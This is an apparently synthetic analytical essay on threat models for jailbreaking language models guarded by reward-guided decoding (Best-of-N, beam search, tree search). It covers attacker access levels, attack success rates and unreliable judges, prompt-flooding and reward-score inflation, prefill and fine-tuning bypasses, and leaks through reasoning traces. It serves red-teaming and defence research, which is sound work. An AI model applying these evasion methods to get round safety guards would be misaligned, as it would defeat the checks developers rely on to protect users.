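# Threat models for stress-testing reward-guided decoding: white-box and black-box adversaries

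## How a reward model can guard a language model, and what a threat model states

In reward-guided decoding, a large language model of the kind behind chatbots writes text, a reward model gives the text a numerical score, and the scores determine what the user sees. Developers can train the reward model to give safe text high scores and harmful text low ones. The two models then work as a defence, because if the language model drafts both a dangerous response and a harmless one, the user sees the harmless one.

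Researchers test such defences by attacking them. A threat model states what the attacker has to work with, and a test result means little without it. In *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, ICML 2026), the attacker has the language model and the rules of the search but not the reward model.

### Sampling and jailbreaks

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the slightly longer text, until it draws a special end token or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole answer $y = (y_1, \dots, y_K)$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

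$$\Pr(y \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr(y_k \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{k-1})$$

A setting called temperature raises or lowers the chance of drawing less likely tokens, and most systems also exclude very unlikely ones. The randomness of the draw matters for safety because the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and compliance on the next.

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give the harmful answer anyway. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, where the user works against the model's designer, from prompt injections, where an outsider works against the user. The outsider might, for instance, plant instructions in a web page that the model will read.

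Many jailbreaks are found by automated search. *IMMUNE* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) formulates this search as the optimisation problem of finding the addition to the prompt that maximises the probability of the first few tokens of a compliant answer. Targeting only these tokens can be enough because, according to earlier work cited in the paper, safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer.

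They argue for a guard at decoding time because developers train a model on a fixed spread of prompts, and an attacker can always look for prompts outside it. A reward model acts only after the attacker has committed to a prompt, so it can respond to what that prompt produced. Nasr and colleagues hold that the attacker moves second. I don't think these claims conflict. The guard moves last within a single exchange, but it then stays the same for weeks while the attacker studies it and tries again, so the attacker moves last over that longer period.

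### Three ways to search

Nahin and colleagues write $M$ for the language model, $T$ for the search procedure and $r$ for the reward model. From a prompt $x$, $M$ spans a tree $G(x; M)$ of all the answers it could give. The search procedure explores a small part of that tree, calls $r$ for scores, and returns one answer:

$$y^* = T(x; M, r, G(x; M))$$

$T$ is a set of rules for how many candidates to generate, how to extend them, and which to keep. Three such sets are common.

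Best-of-N is the simplest method. The system independently draws N complete answers from $M$ for the same prompt, then calls $r$ once on each and returns the answer with the highest score. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) lists Best-of-N among the defences that act during decoding, rather than those that filter the prompt or inspect the output afterwards. It also reports an interpretation that the method helps because the language model can already produce some safe answers, and selection picks them out.

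Beam search keeps a fixed number of unfinished answers, called the beam. At each step, it extends every answer with several possible next tokens. Ordinary beam search keeps the most probable of the extended answers, while reward-guided beam search calls $r$ on each one and keeps the highest-scoring. Writing 32 tokens with four answers in the beam and eight possible next tokens for each takes roughly 1,000 calls (4 × 8 × 32). *SAFFRON-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model that scores every possible next token in one call, which reduces the number in this example to about 128.

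Monte Carlo tree search, famous from programs that play Go, repeats a cycle:

1. Walk down the tree built so far to a promising node. The usual rule weighs the node's average score, $Q/n$, against a term $\sqrt{\ln n_{\text{parent}}/n}$ that is large for nodes with few visits $n$, so that the search doesn't fix too early on one branch.
2. Add new nodes beneath it.
3. Get a score for one of the new nodes. This is where the search calls $r$.
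4. Pass the score back up the path, updating the averages and visit counts along the way.

In the version that Nahin and colleagues attack, each node is a whole answer rather than a fragment. $M$ writes a first answer, a critique step lists its faults, and a refinement step produces a new version. The search is limited to three children per node and three rounds. The system returns the first answer's most-visited child, so a high score helps an answer only by increasing its visits.

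In their Best-of-N experiments, $r$ is a trained reward model, but in their tree search it is a language model prompted to grade. A finding about one may not apply to the other.

### Finished and unfinished answers

Best-of-N needs a reward model that can score finished answers, while beam search needs one that can also score unfinished ones. Scoring an unfinished answer is harder because the harm may lie in words that $M$ has not written yet.

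Ghosal and colleagues define the second kind of score by means of the first. Let $R_{\text{safe}}$ be the reward of a finished answer. For an unfinished text $s$ (the prompt and the answer so far) and a possible next token $z$, they set

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s, z) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[R_{\text{safe}}([s, z], \tau)\right]$$

where $\tau$ is the rest of the answer as the language model would write it. $Q_{\text{safe}}$ is a forecast: the average final score if $M$ were to carry on alone from this point. Their decoder draws the next token with probability proportional to $M$'s own probability times $\exp(Q_{\text{safe}}/\alpha)$. A small $\alpha$ hands most of the control to the reward model, and a large one leaves $M$ nearly as it was.

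Forecasting harm token by token can lead a guard to refuse harmless requests. *Calibrating Inference Time Alignment with Sequence-level Risk Accumulation* (Tan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to kill a process in Linux, a routine task. A guard that scores each token flags "kill" and refuses. The paper's system, SEAT, keeps a running average of the risk along each branch and refuses only when all the branches have become too risky. Averaging presumably also dampens true alarms, so averaging over more tokens would reduce false refusals but miss more real harms.

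### Why selection protects

The arithmetic behind Best-of-N is short. Suppose each candidate is harmful with probability $p$, the candidates are independent, and $r$ gives every safe answer a higher score than every harmful one. The system then returns a harmful answer only if all N candidates are harmful, and the chance of that is

$$\Pr(\text{harmful output}) = p^N$$

For N = 8 and $p$ = 0.5 this is 0.004, so a language model that gives a harmful answer half the time becomes a system that gives one once in 256 times. At $p$ = 0.9 the figure is 0.43. An attack that raises $p$ from 0.5 to 0.9 less than doubles the bare language model's rate of harmful answers, but it multiplies the guarded system's rate by about 110. Adding candidates can make up for this only to a point. Getting the system's rate below one in a hundred takes 7 candidates at $p$ = 0.5, 44 at $p$ = 0.9 and 459 at $p$ = 0.99.

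All of this rests on three assumptions: a fixed $p$, independence and perfect ranking. None of them is safe.

Treating $p$ as fixed is wrong because it varies between requests and because the attacker is trying to raise it. If half of all requests always produced harm and the other half never did, the average $p$ would be 0.5. Best-of-8 would then fail on half of the requests, whereas a fixed $p$ of 0.5 would imply failure on only 0.4 percent. Real systems also vary between requests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, sampled many answers from Llama 2 models to each of 100 harmful requests. The average rate of harmful answers barely changed with temperature, except at the very top of the range, but the rates for individual requests changed considerably.

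Best-of-N candidates are independent only in the sense that, for a given prompt, each is drawn without regard to the others. They all come from the same model and the same prompt, so whatever pushes one towards harm pushes all of them. For beam search and the tree search of Nahin and colleagues, $p^N$ isn't even a rough guide, because candidates in beam search often share their opening words and later answers in the tree search are revisions of earlier ones.

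Ghosal and colleagues concede that their reward model is probably imperfect at ranking answers and itself open to attack. One of the reward models that Nahin and colleagues use is 69 percent accurate on the validation part of a well-known set of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers. That is far from perfect, though it doesn't directly measure how well the model separates harmful answers from safe ones.

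Suppose the system draws $N = 8$ candidates, each harmful with probability $p = 0.1$. With a perfect reward model, the output is harmful once in a hundred million times. With a reward model that scores at random, the probability is 0.1, the same as with no guard, however many candidates the system draws. If the reward model scores harmful answers above safe ones, the output is harmful whenever at least one candidate is, which has probability $1 - (1-p)^N$, or 0.57. An attacker who can mislead the reward model badly enough therefore makes the system more dangerous than the language model alone, and drawing more candidates then increases the danger.

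### The parts of a threat model

Attackers differ in what they can do. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a vocabulary published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things. A threat model should also state how many tries the attacker gets, since an attacker with three million tries can do more than one with three.

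In an invented example, a chain of hardware stores runs a chatbot for repair questions. The chatbot uses a language model that anyone can download, Best-of-8 sampling, and a reward model that the company trained and keeps private.

The adversary's goal is a usable answer to a question the company's policy forbids answering, such as how to defeat the locks the company sells. The threat model must state this goal exactly, because it is much easier to get a rude remark for a screenshot, or an answer that sounds forbidden but wouldn't work.

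The adversary's knowledge comes from a talk by one of the company's engineers, who named the language model and mentioned the eight candidates but said nothing about the reward model. In the NIST vocabulary a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system and a black-box attacker has little or none beyond the ability to send queries, with gray-box for everything in between. This adversary is gray-box. Nasr and colleagues divide black-box access further, according to whether the attacker sees the model's output probabilities or just the text. (Nahin and colleagues use "white-box" more narrowly, for access to $M$ and $T$ without $r$.)

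The adversary can type messages and read the replies, but can't change the temperature, see the seven rejected candidates or their scores, or dictate how an answer begins. The last restriction matters because Qiu and colleagues test defences with an attack that fixes the opening words of the answer, which requires an interface that lets users do so. Their results therefore have little bearing on a plain chat window, but they would matter a great deal if the company started selling API access.

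The adversary's budget is forty messages a day, plus whatever computing power it can rent to experiment on a private copy of the language model. Nasr and colleagues assume a large amount of computing power because they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break in a day can't claim to be secure because of the computation an attack requires. A company worried about casual attackers might reasonably assume less computing power, as long as it says so.

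### Attack success rate

The usual result of such a test is an attack success rate, or ASR. Nahin and colleagues define it as follows. An adversary $A$ turns a harmful request $x$ into an attack $A(x)$. Let $C(y)$ be 1 if the output $y$ violates the safety rules and 0 if not, and let $D$ be a distribution of harmful requests. Then

$$\text{ASR} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[C\big(T(A(x); M, r, G)\big)\right]$$

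It is the share of harmful requests that end in a harmful final output. In practice, researchers average over a list of such requests. Nahin and colleagues use AdvBench, a public set of 520.

The definition doesn't specify how many tries an attacker gets per request. If one try succeeds with probability $q$, at least one of $K$ independent tries succeeds with probability $1 - (1-q)^K$. This is the attacker's counterpart to $p^N$, and it grows quickly with $K$. Chouldechova and colleagues critique a published comparison in which one attack scored 0.89 with 392 tries per request and another scored 0.31 with one. Over 392 tries, a 1 percent chance per try becomes a 98 percent chance of at least one success. Even if all three assumptions hold and $p$ = 0.5, an adversary who sends the hardware chatbot forty messages a day has about a 14 percent chance of getting a harmful answer on the first day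 and about a 67 percent chance within a week.

The definition also hides a difficulty inside $C$. Somebody or something has to decide which outputs are harmful, and with thousands of outputs it's nearly always a program, the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues separate the true criterion from the judge that stands in for it. If the true success rate is $\alpha$, and the judge flags a fraction TPR of the harmful outputs and a fraction FPR of the harmless ones, the expected result is

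$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1 - \alpha)$$

In their example, two systems have the same true rate of 0.5, and a judge is 80 percent accurate on both. The measured rates are 0.60 and 0.46 because the judge's mix of false positives and false negatives differs between the systems.

Judges can differ by far more than that. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, ran four judges on the same 596 human-labelled responses. A purpose-built classifier caught 97 percent of the harmful responses, while three general language models prompted to grade caught 65, 17 and 6 percent. Gao's figures imply that about 45 percent of the responses were harmful by the human labels, but the four judges would have produced ASRs of roughly 53, 36, 8 and 3 percent. The three general models were small, and Gao didn't tune their instructions, so careful users should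 get better results. Still, a reader who sees "ASR 3%" in an abstract can't tell whether the defence was strong or the judge missed most of the harmful responses.

Errors in the other direction are also common. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected 6,642 human labels on the outputs of attacked models and found that established safety judges did little better than chance. One judge scored between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance. The test is harsh because people labelled only outputs that another automatic judge had already flagged, which excludes the plain refusals that any judge gets right. But it is appropriate for attacks that sample up to 10,000 times per request until a judge flags an output. In one comparison, an attack of this kind had the highest ASR before a correction for false alarms and the lowest after it.

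The choice of judge seems to affect models' rankings less than their attack success rates. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) compares a keyword judge with a language-model judge on 79 models. The judges give different attack success rates but rank the models in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.87. This agreement lends some support to claims that one system is weaker than another, but not to claims that a system is safe.

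Nahin and colleagues use the simplest kind of judge in their own experiments. Their formal definition refers to outputs that violate a safety constraint, but their code checks for stock refusal phrases and counts an attack as successful if it finds none. A rambling, useless or off-topic answer can therefore count as a success, so their ASRs are best read as non-refusal rates.

Tan and colleagues chose a trained judge, Llama Guard 3 1B, because a check for refusal phrases can miss harmful content. They also count how often their system refuses harmless requests. Any ASR should be reported with this count, because a chatbot that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. But SEAT's reward model, which comes from Qiu and colleagues, is a fine-tuned version of the same Llama Guard model, so it may share blind spots with the judge. If both miss a harmful answer, the ASR would not include it. Tan and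 colleagues address this by also using a second, unrelated language model as a judge.

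## Full access to the model and the search procedure

### What the adversary holds

Nahin and colleagues give their white-box adversary full access to $M$ and $T$. They withhold $r$ because an adversary who had it could simply optimise its input against the score. The adversary turns a harmful request $x$ into a new input,

$$x' = \mathcal{A}(x; M, T, r)$$

and succeeds if the answer that the guarded system returns,

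$$y' = T(x'; M, r, G(x'; M)),$$

violates the safety rules.

Full access here means that the adversary can read and run $M$ and $T$. It can change the temperature or anything else on a private copy, but it controls only the input to the target. The attack succeeds only if the search selects a harmful answer. If seven of eight candidates are harmful and $r$ picks the eighth, the attack has failed.

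The $r$ in $\mathcal{A}(x; M, T, r)$ is best read as part of the name of the system under attack. Taken literally, the formula lets the attack depend on the reward model, but the accompanying text rules this out and the attack procedure does not use the reward model. The procedure starts from the harmful request, $M$, $T$, a fixed set of affirmative tokens of the kind that open a compliant answer, and a few settings for the size of the search. For each trial prompt, it samples a set of candidates and scores the prompt, from their text alone, on how varied they are and how close they come to the affirmative tokens. It recombines the highest-scoring prompts and returns the top one without checking whether it would succeed against the guarded system. In Best-of-N, $r$ matters only afterwards, when the researchers count successes.

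The attack therefore uses much less than full access. It doesn't use weights, gradients or probabilities, so anyone who could send prompts to an unguarded $M$ and read the replies could run it against Best-of-N. The private copy mainly lets the attacker generate more answers. Nahin and colleagues use 32 prompts in each of 25 rounds, with eight candidates per prompt, which comes to about 6,400 answers for each harmful request. The hardware company's chatbot accepts forty messages a day, so sending the same 800 prompts would take twenty days, and the attacker would see only one of every eight answers.

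A real attacker's copy would also lack the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator puts in front of every conversation. The experiments used the same generic one-sentence prompt for every model. The hardware company's prompt would be longer and private, and it would change which candidates $M$ generates. Access to $M$ and $T$ doesn't obviously include this prompt.

### White-box access to which model?

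Nasr and colleagues define white-box access as complete knowledge of "the target model", including its parameters and internal states, along with the ability to compute gradients. They also assume, as cryptographers have long done, that the attacker knows the system's design, which would include $T$.

This is clear enough for a bare language model, but a guarded system contains two models, so "the target model" could mean $M$ alone or $M$ and $r$ together. If it means both, the adversary of Nahin and colleagues has less than white-box access, because it lacks $r$. If it means only $M$, the two definitions roughly agree.

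The labels "white-box" and "black-box" are used loosely even for single models. *AISafetyLab* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit that collects 13 attacks, adds a gray-box class for attackers who see the output text and its log probabilities. It puts AutoDAN, the genetic search that Nahin and colleagues extend, in this class, although the paper's own survey of earlier work lists AutoDAN as white-box. Nahin and colleagues replace AutoDAN's objective with one that needs only text, yet they test the result under a white-box threat model. Listing what the attacker sees, part by part, is more informative than using these labels.

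| Attacker | $M$'s weights | $M$'s output probabilities | $T$ | Candidate pool | $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access to the whole system | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Nahin and colleagues, white-box, Best-of-N | yes | yes | yes | can draw similar pools | no |
| Nahin and colleagues, white-box, tree search | yes | yes | yes | only with $r$ or a stand-in | no |
| What their attack reads in Best-of-N | no | no | yes | yes, as text | no |
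| Nasr and colleagues, white-box | yes | yes | yes, as part of the design | not stated | not stated |
| Nasr and colleagues, black-box with logits | no | yes | yes, as part of the design | no | no |
| Nasr and colleagues, generation only | no | no | yes, as part of the design | no | no |
| Zhang and colleagues, gray-box | no | yes | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| Nahin and colleagues, black-box | no | no | no | no | no |

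### Running the search without the reward model

An attacker who knows the rules of a search can't always run it. Best-of-N is the easy case because the system draws all its candidates before it calls $r$, so the pool depends only on $M$, the prompt, N and the sampling settings. The attacker can't obtain the exact pool the target will draw, but can draw as many similar pools as it wants.

The attacker can't tell which candidate $r$ will rank highest. How much this matters depends on $p$, the probability that a candidate is harmful. If the $N$ candidates are independent, the chance of a harmful output lies between $p^N$, when $r$ ranks every safe answer above every harmful one, and $1 - (1-p)^N$, when it ranks harmful answers first. For $N = 8$ and $p = 0.5$, the range runs from 0.4 percent to 99.6 percent, so an attacker who has measured $p$ on a private copy still knows almost nothing about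 its chances. At $p = 0.99$, the range runs from 92 percent to practically 100 percent. An attack that makes nearly every candidate harmful therefore doesn't require knowledge of $r$, because there are few safe candidates left to select.

Tree search is harder to run without $r$, because $r$ decides which branches to extend. In a reward-guided beam search with four partial answers in the beam and eight possible next tokens for each, $r$ selects 4 of 32 extensions at every step. There are 35,960 possible selections, and each gives $M$ a different set of answers to continue. An attacker with $M$ and $T$ but no $r$ therefore cannot run the search without substituting another reward model, and the results then depend on how closely the substitute's rankings match those of $r$.

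Nahin and colleagues state one threat model for both kinds of search. Their tree-search experiments probably avoid the problem of an attacker who has the model $M$ but not the reward model $r$, though in a way that makes them a poor test of it. The experiments used *LLM MCTS Inference*, an open-source package in which the user names a single model. Its documentation mentions no separate reward model, so $M$ presumably grades the answers itself. If so, anyone who has $M$ also has $r$. The documentation also presents the package as a way to get more accurate answers, with school mathematics problems as the test, so its scores probably measure general quality rather than safety.

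There is a stranger problem. Nahin and colleagues give enough detail to work through their main configuration, three children and three rounds, by hand:

1. The search writes three revisions of the first answer and rates one of them, chosen at random.
2. The selection rule gives unvisited nodes infinite priority. The search therefore moves to a revision it hasn't visited, whatever rating the other one got, then writes three further revisions beneath it and rates one of those.
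3. The same rule sends the search to the last unvisited revision.

The system is supposed to return the most-visited revision, but all three now have one visit. Ratings could not affect the choice until a fourth round, and the search ends before then. The smaller configuration that Nahin and colleagues tried, with two children and two rounds, ends in the same kind of tie. If the code matches the description, the outputs would have been the same whatever the ratings were. The tree-search results would then show how an attack affects a model that revises its own answers without a working guard.

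### An attacker who can skip the defence

Someone who holds the weights of $M$ can bypass the guard by running $M$ alone, without $T$ or $r$. They can also dictate the opening words of the answer, which was enough to get harmful answers from an undefended Llama 3 8B about 90 percent of the time in tests by Qiu and colleagues. Or they can retrain the model. Qiu and colleagues cite a 2024 result in which researchers undid the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo for 20 cents through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. A company can close such a service, but it can't take back weights that people have downloaded.

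Qiu and colleagues accept the consequence. Among the limitations of their work they state that this kind of defence applies only to closed-source models.

How much the objection matters depends on what the attacker wants. If the hardware chatbot's adversary wants general information about defeating locks and $M$ can provide it, the adversary can get it from a private copy of $M$, so the company's guard makes no difference. The guard may still stop customers who can't or won't run their own model, but they aren't white-box adversaries. But it can matter to a white-box adversary who wants unpublished service manuals that the company has put in the chatbot's prompt, because a downloaded copy of $M$ doesn't contain them.

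Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, tested deployments of this sort with open-weight models in roles such as a hospital's patient portal and a tax office. Each system prompt held invented records for three people and a rule against telling the logged-in user anything about the other two. The attacker was an ordinary user without access to the weights. When this user quoted a wrong value from another person's record and asked for a correction, the 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus, a Swiss model, disclosed protected data in 96 percent of requests. Anyone can download Apertus. The download doesn't include a deployment's records, but an attacker could add made-up records to a private copy's prompt and practice requests until one worked.

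The white-box assumption fits well when a hosted defence surrounds a public model and protects something that isn't in the weights. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) assumes an attacker with less access, who can only send and read text. It describes this as realistic for both commercial and open-weight models when a provider serves them through an interface. For open-weight models, that seems too favourable to the defender, because an attacker who knows or can guess which model is running can get a copy the same day.

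The other use is a developer's own worst-case test. A developer has every part of the system and can give the test attacker more access than any outsider is likely to have. Any attack available to someone without $M$ and $T$ is also available to someone with them, so a defence that withstands the best white-box attack also withstands any attack by someone with less access. A successful white-box attack reveals a weakness but doesn't show whether outsiders could find and use it. A low ASR in a white-box test is also weaker reassurance than it would be if the test included the best possible attack, because experiments try only the attacks somebody has thought of.

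### When the attacker can read the reasoning

Some assumptions about access never appear in a threat model because they are built into what the researchers score. The clearest example comes from reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before the final answer. This is also inference-time scaling, but the extra computation produces one long text rather than many candidates.

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more computation for reasoning and attacked them in a range of ways. The share of successful attacks fell towards zero in many settings. The main exception was requests for harmful information, where the rules are ambiguous and attackers kept finding phrasings that a model could answer without clearly breaking the rules. The researchers scored final answers, which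 is a natural choice if the attacker sees nothing else.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, asked what happens if the attacker can also read the model's reasoning. Many open models show their reasoning, as did at least one commercial interface at the time. They took 12 open reasoning models of up to 32 billion parameters and set the reasoning length to between 100 and 16,000 tokens. If a model reached the limit, they cut off its reasoning and made it answer, and if it stopped early, they appended the word "Wait" to make it continue.

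They ran three tests and measured robustness as the share of attacks that a model resisted:

- Prompt injection: 500 tasks in which the material to be processed also contained an unrelated instruction, which the model was supposed to ignore.
- Prompt extraction: 570 attempts to get a model to reveal a secret password in its instructions.
- Harmful requests: 450 requests in 45 categories, with GPT-4o-mini judging whether the model refused.

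When only the final answers were scored, more reasoning improved robustness or did not reduce it. As the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 16,000 tokens, QwQ-32B's robustness to injection rose from about 35 to 75 percent, and its robustness to extraction from about 60 to 80 percent. Robustness to harmful requests changed little, and Qwen3-8B stayed near 70 percent throughout.

Wu and colleagues then scored the reasoning itself, and the trend reversed, although they had changed only which part of the output they counted as visible to the attacker. As the limit rose, the robustness of R1-Qwen-14B to injection fell from about 90 percent to below 20 percent, and its robustness to extraction fell by roughly 60 percent. On harmful requests, the models' robustness fell by between 20 and 40 percent.

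They explain the reversal with a short argument. If every token of reasoning has at least some small probability $p_*$ of being one that the attacker wants, whatever came before it, then the chance that at least one such token appears in $L$ tokens is

$$\Pr(\text{leak}) \ge 1 - (1 - p_*)^L$$

With $p_*$ at one in ten thousand, this is 1 percent for 100 tokens and 80 percent for 16,000. The assumption of a constant minimum risk per token is weak. A model that is consistently refusing may generate thousands of tokens with almost no chance of a leak, and the experiments forced some models to keep generating after they would have stopped. The formula makes it plausible that leaks increase with length, but it can't predict how fast.

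Wu and colleagues point out that the largest of these drops is also the least worrying. Someone who plants an instruction in a document usually wants the system to act on it, and gains little if the model mentions the instruction in its reasoning but then ignores it. Extraction is different, because a thief can use a password whether it appears in the reasoning or the answer. Harmful requests are similar, since the reasoning may contain the dangerous details even when the model refuses in its answer. The case for a real reversal therefore rests mostly on extraction, with more modest support from harmful requests.

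Other studies of private data broadly agree. In Otroshi Shahreza's tests, turning on reasoning cut the share of Qwen3 8B's answers that leaked a protected record from 55 to 42 percent, but the share rose to 65 percent when leaks in the reasoning were also counted. Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely leaked records in its answers, but half of its replies exposed them once the reasoning was included. Telling models to keep personal data out of their reasoning made no significant difference to leaks there. *Leaky Thoughts* (2025) also found that most models followed an instruction to use placeholders in their reasoning less than 1 percent of the time. However, in *Safer Reasoning Traces*, Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026) varied the length of the reasoning in several model families and found that more reasoning raised leakage in some and lowered it in others. Wu and colleagues' "inverse scaling law"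 is therefore probably only a tendency.

Hiding the reasoning restores the original result only if the reasoning stays hidden. Wu and colleagues cite a public competition in which people got o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal theirs at least ten times each, in fewer than 8,000 attempts. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026) studies an attacker who sees only the visible replies and uses prompts to try to extract the reasoning and train another model on it. Ahrend and colleagues also count people who later gain access to stored logs as attackers, and changing the chat window doesn't keep them out. Some harm can occur even if nobody reads the reasoning. When Wu and colleagues let models call simulated tools while reasoning, the share of planted instructions that Phi-4-reasoning resisted fell from 100 to about 87 percent as the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens.

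Wu and colleagues didn't test Best-of-N, but its rejected candidates are much like hidden reasoning. Suppose each candidate is harmful with probability 0.05 and $r$ ranks perfectly. A user who sees only the selected answer will almost never see a harmful one, and the ASR as Nahin and colleagues define it is close to zero. Someone who can read the whole pool, perhaps through an interface that returns every candidate with its score, finds at least one harmful answer 34 percent of the time with 8 candidates and 96 percent with 64.

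## Why access to the reward model is said to make the attack trivial

An interface that returned every candidate with its score would also give an attacker a number to optimise. Nahin and colleagues withhold $r$ from the attacker for this reason. They argue in a single sentence that access to $r$ would make an attack to reduce the reward trivial, but they don't run that attack or cite anyone who has.

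With the missing steps filled in, the argument goes like this:

1. $r$ tracks safety, so a low score means a harmful answer.
2. The attacker can find out what $r$ scores a given text.
3. The attacker can find inputs that push the score down.
4. The attack then succeeds whatever the search does, so its success says nothing about the search.

Step 2 is true by assumption, since the question is what an attacker with $r$ could do. Whether outsiders can get $r$, or a good enough copy, is a separate matter. The other three steps need qualifying, and "reduce the reward" describes only one of two attacks that $r$ makes possible.

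### Flooding the pool and inflating a score

Let $H$ be the harmful candidates in a Best-of-N pool and $S$ the safe ones. The system returns a harmful answer if $S$ is empty, or if

$$\max_{i \in H} r(y_i) > \max_{i \in S} r(y_i)$$

An attacker can flood the pool by making $M$ generate only harmful candidates. $S$ is then empty, so even a perfect reward model can't lead to a safe answer. The attacker can also inflate a score so that a harmful candidate outscores the safe ones still in the pool. This takes only one harmful candidate, but $r$ has to score it incorrectly.

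Suppose $r$ gives scores between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 is supposed to mean that an answer is safe. Here are three pools of three candidates:

| Pool | Scores | Mean | Maximum | Returned answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safe answer, two harmful | 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.95 | safe |
| Flooded | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | harmful |
| Inflated | 0.95, 0.97, 0.05 | 0.66 | 0.97 | harmful |

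An attacker who tries to lower the mean reward will choose the top pool over the flooded one, and the attack will fail. Flooding works only if it lowers the maximum, because a single safe answer with a good score is enough to defeat the attack. In the inflated pool, $r$ gives 0.97 to a harmful answer. Both the mean and the maximum are higher there than in the top pool, so an attacker trying to reduce the reward would discard a prompt that works.

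The difference between mean and maximum is easy to miss because most attacks are against a single answer. Ghosal and colleagues describe the attacker as choosing prompts that minimise the expected safety reward of the language model's answer, with a penalty for prompts that stray too far from ordinary ones. That is the right target against a bare $M$, which is what their formula describes. Against Best-of-N, a flooding attacker should minimise

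$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{i \le N} r(y_i)\right]$$

and the two targets drift apart as $N$ grows. Take a prompt that produces an answer scoring 0.95 one time in five and 0.05 the rest of the time. Its mean score is 0.23, which looks like a nearly complete success. With eight candidates, though, the pool contains at least one safe answer 83 percent of the time. A prompt whose answers always score 0.4 has a much higher mean and beats the system every time.

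Ghosal and colleagues also prove a bound on how much their guard's expected safety reward can fall when prompts are adversarial. They measure the loss using the guard's own reward, so a harmful answer that $r$ scores highly counts as no loss. The bound therefore doesn't cover score inflation.

Flooding is an odd reason to withhold $r$, since an attacker can try to flood the pool without it, as Nahin and colleagues do. An attacker could use an accurate $r$ to identify harmful answers, but could do so about as well by reading them or running a public safety classifier over them. Access to $r$ does matter for score inflation, because without it the attacker cannot know which harmful answers $r$ overrates.

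### Three meanings of "trivial"

Calling an attack trivial could mean that it is easy to describe, that it is sure to succeed, or that its success is no evidence of how well the defense resists other attacks. Opening a door with its key is trivial for a burglar in all three senses, but an attack that uses access to the reward model can be trivial in one sense and not another.

The attack is easy to state. An attacker with $r$ could keep the genetic search of Nahin and colleagues and rank each prompt by the highest score among its candidate answers. This would require one call to $r$ per answer, which takes little compute compared with generating the answer.

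An attack on the reward model $r$ could be called trivial because it is easy, because it is sure to succeed, or because it reveals little about the search. Whether it is sure to succeed is an empirical question, and its chance of success is easy to overestimate. The case for excluding $r$ depends on the third sense, which doesn't follow from the other two. Even an easy attack could reveal a good deal about how much a search procedure relies on $r$'s scores, and a very difficult one could still reveal only a flaw in $r$.

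### Does a low reward mean a harmful answer?

People often train reward models on general preferences, and a refusal usually doesn't help the person who asked. If the hardware company's chatbot ranked candidates with such a model, "Sorry, I can't help with that" might score 0.3 while a clear explanation of how to defeat a lock scored 0.8. An attacker who pushed the reward down would then push the chatbot towards refusing. The company would still have a problem, because the reward model it used as a safeguard would favour harmful answers without any optimisation by the attacker.

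This is plausible for PairRM, the reward model in the main experiments of Nahin and colleagues. *RewardBench* (2024), a public benchmark, tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. PairRM gets 90.2 on ordinary chat but 40.1 on safety, where random guessing gets 50. Nahin and colleagues report that PairRM averages 84.62 on a benchmark of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but an average can hide a weakness in one of those qualities. Another of their reward models, OpenAssistant's deberta-v3-large-v2, gets 75.1 on *RewardBench*'s safety category.

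The choice between these two reward models changes the results. Against Llama 3.1 8B with eight candidates, the attack of Nahin and colleagues has an ASR of 46.5 percent when PairRM ranks the candidates and 27.0 percent when the OpenAssistant model does. ToxiGuardRail, the third reward model they tried, gives 30.1 percent. Their attack doesn't use $r$, so the gap probably comes from mixed pools, where PairRM picked a compliant answer and the other models picked a refusal. With Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, the ASR is at least 97 percent whichever reward model they use, as one would expect from pools flooded with compliant answers. Training a reward model to detect harmful text doesn't guarantee a better defense. With Gemma 3 27B, ToxiGuardRail, which was trained specifically for that, gives an ASR of 95.6 percent, slightly worse than PairRM's 92.6.

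Even a reward model that ranks well may not have a meaningful "low". The standard training objective shows the model a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$ to the same prompt, and minimises

$$-\log \frac{e^{r(x, y^+)}}{e^{r(x, y^+)} + e^{r(x, y^-)}}$$

Adding the same constant to both scores leaves this loss unchanged. Training therefore determines how answers to one prompt compare with each other, but not how they compare with answers to a different prompt. An attacker who rewrites a prompt and sees every score fall by three points may not have changed which answer wins. Many real reward models have no equivalent of the toy example's 0.5 threshold, although a classifier trained to label single texts as harmful or harmless comes closer to having one.

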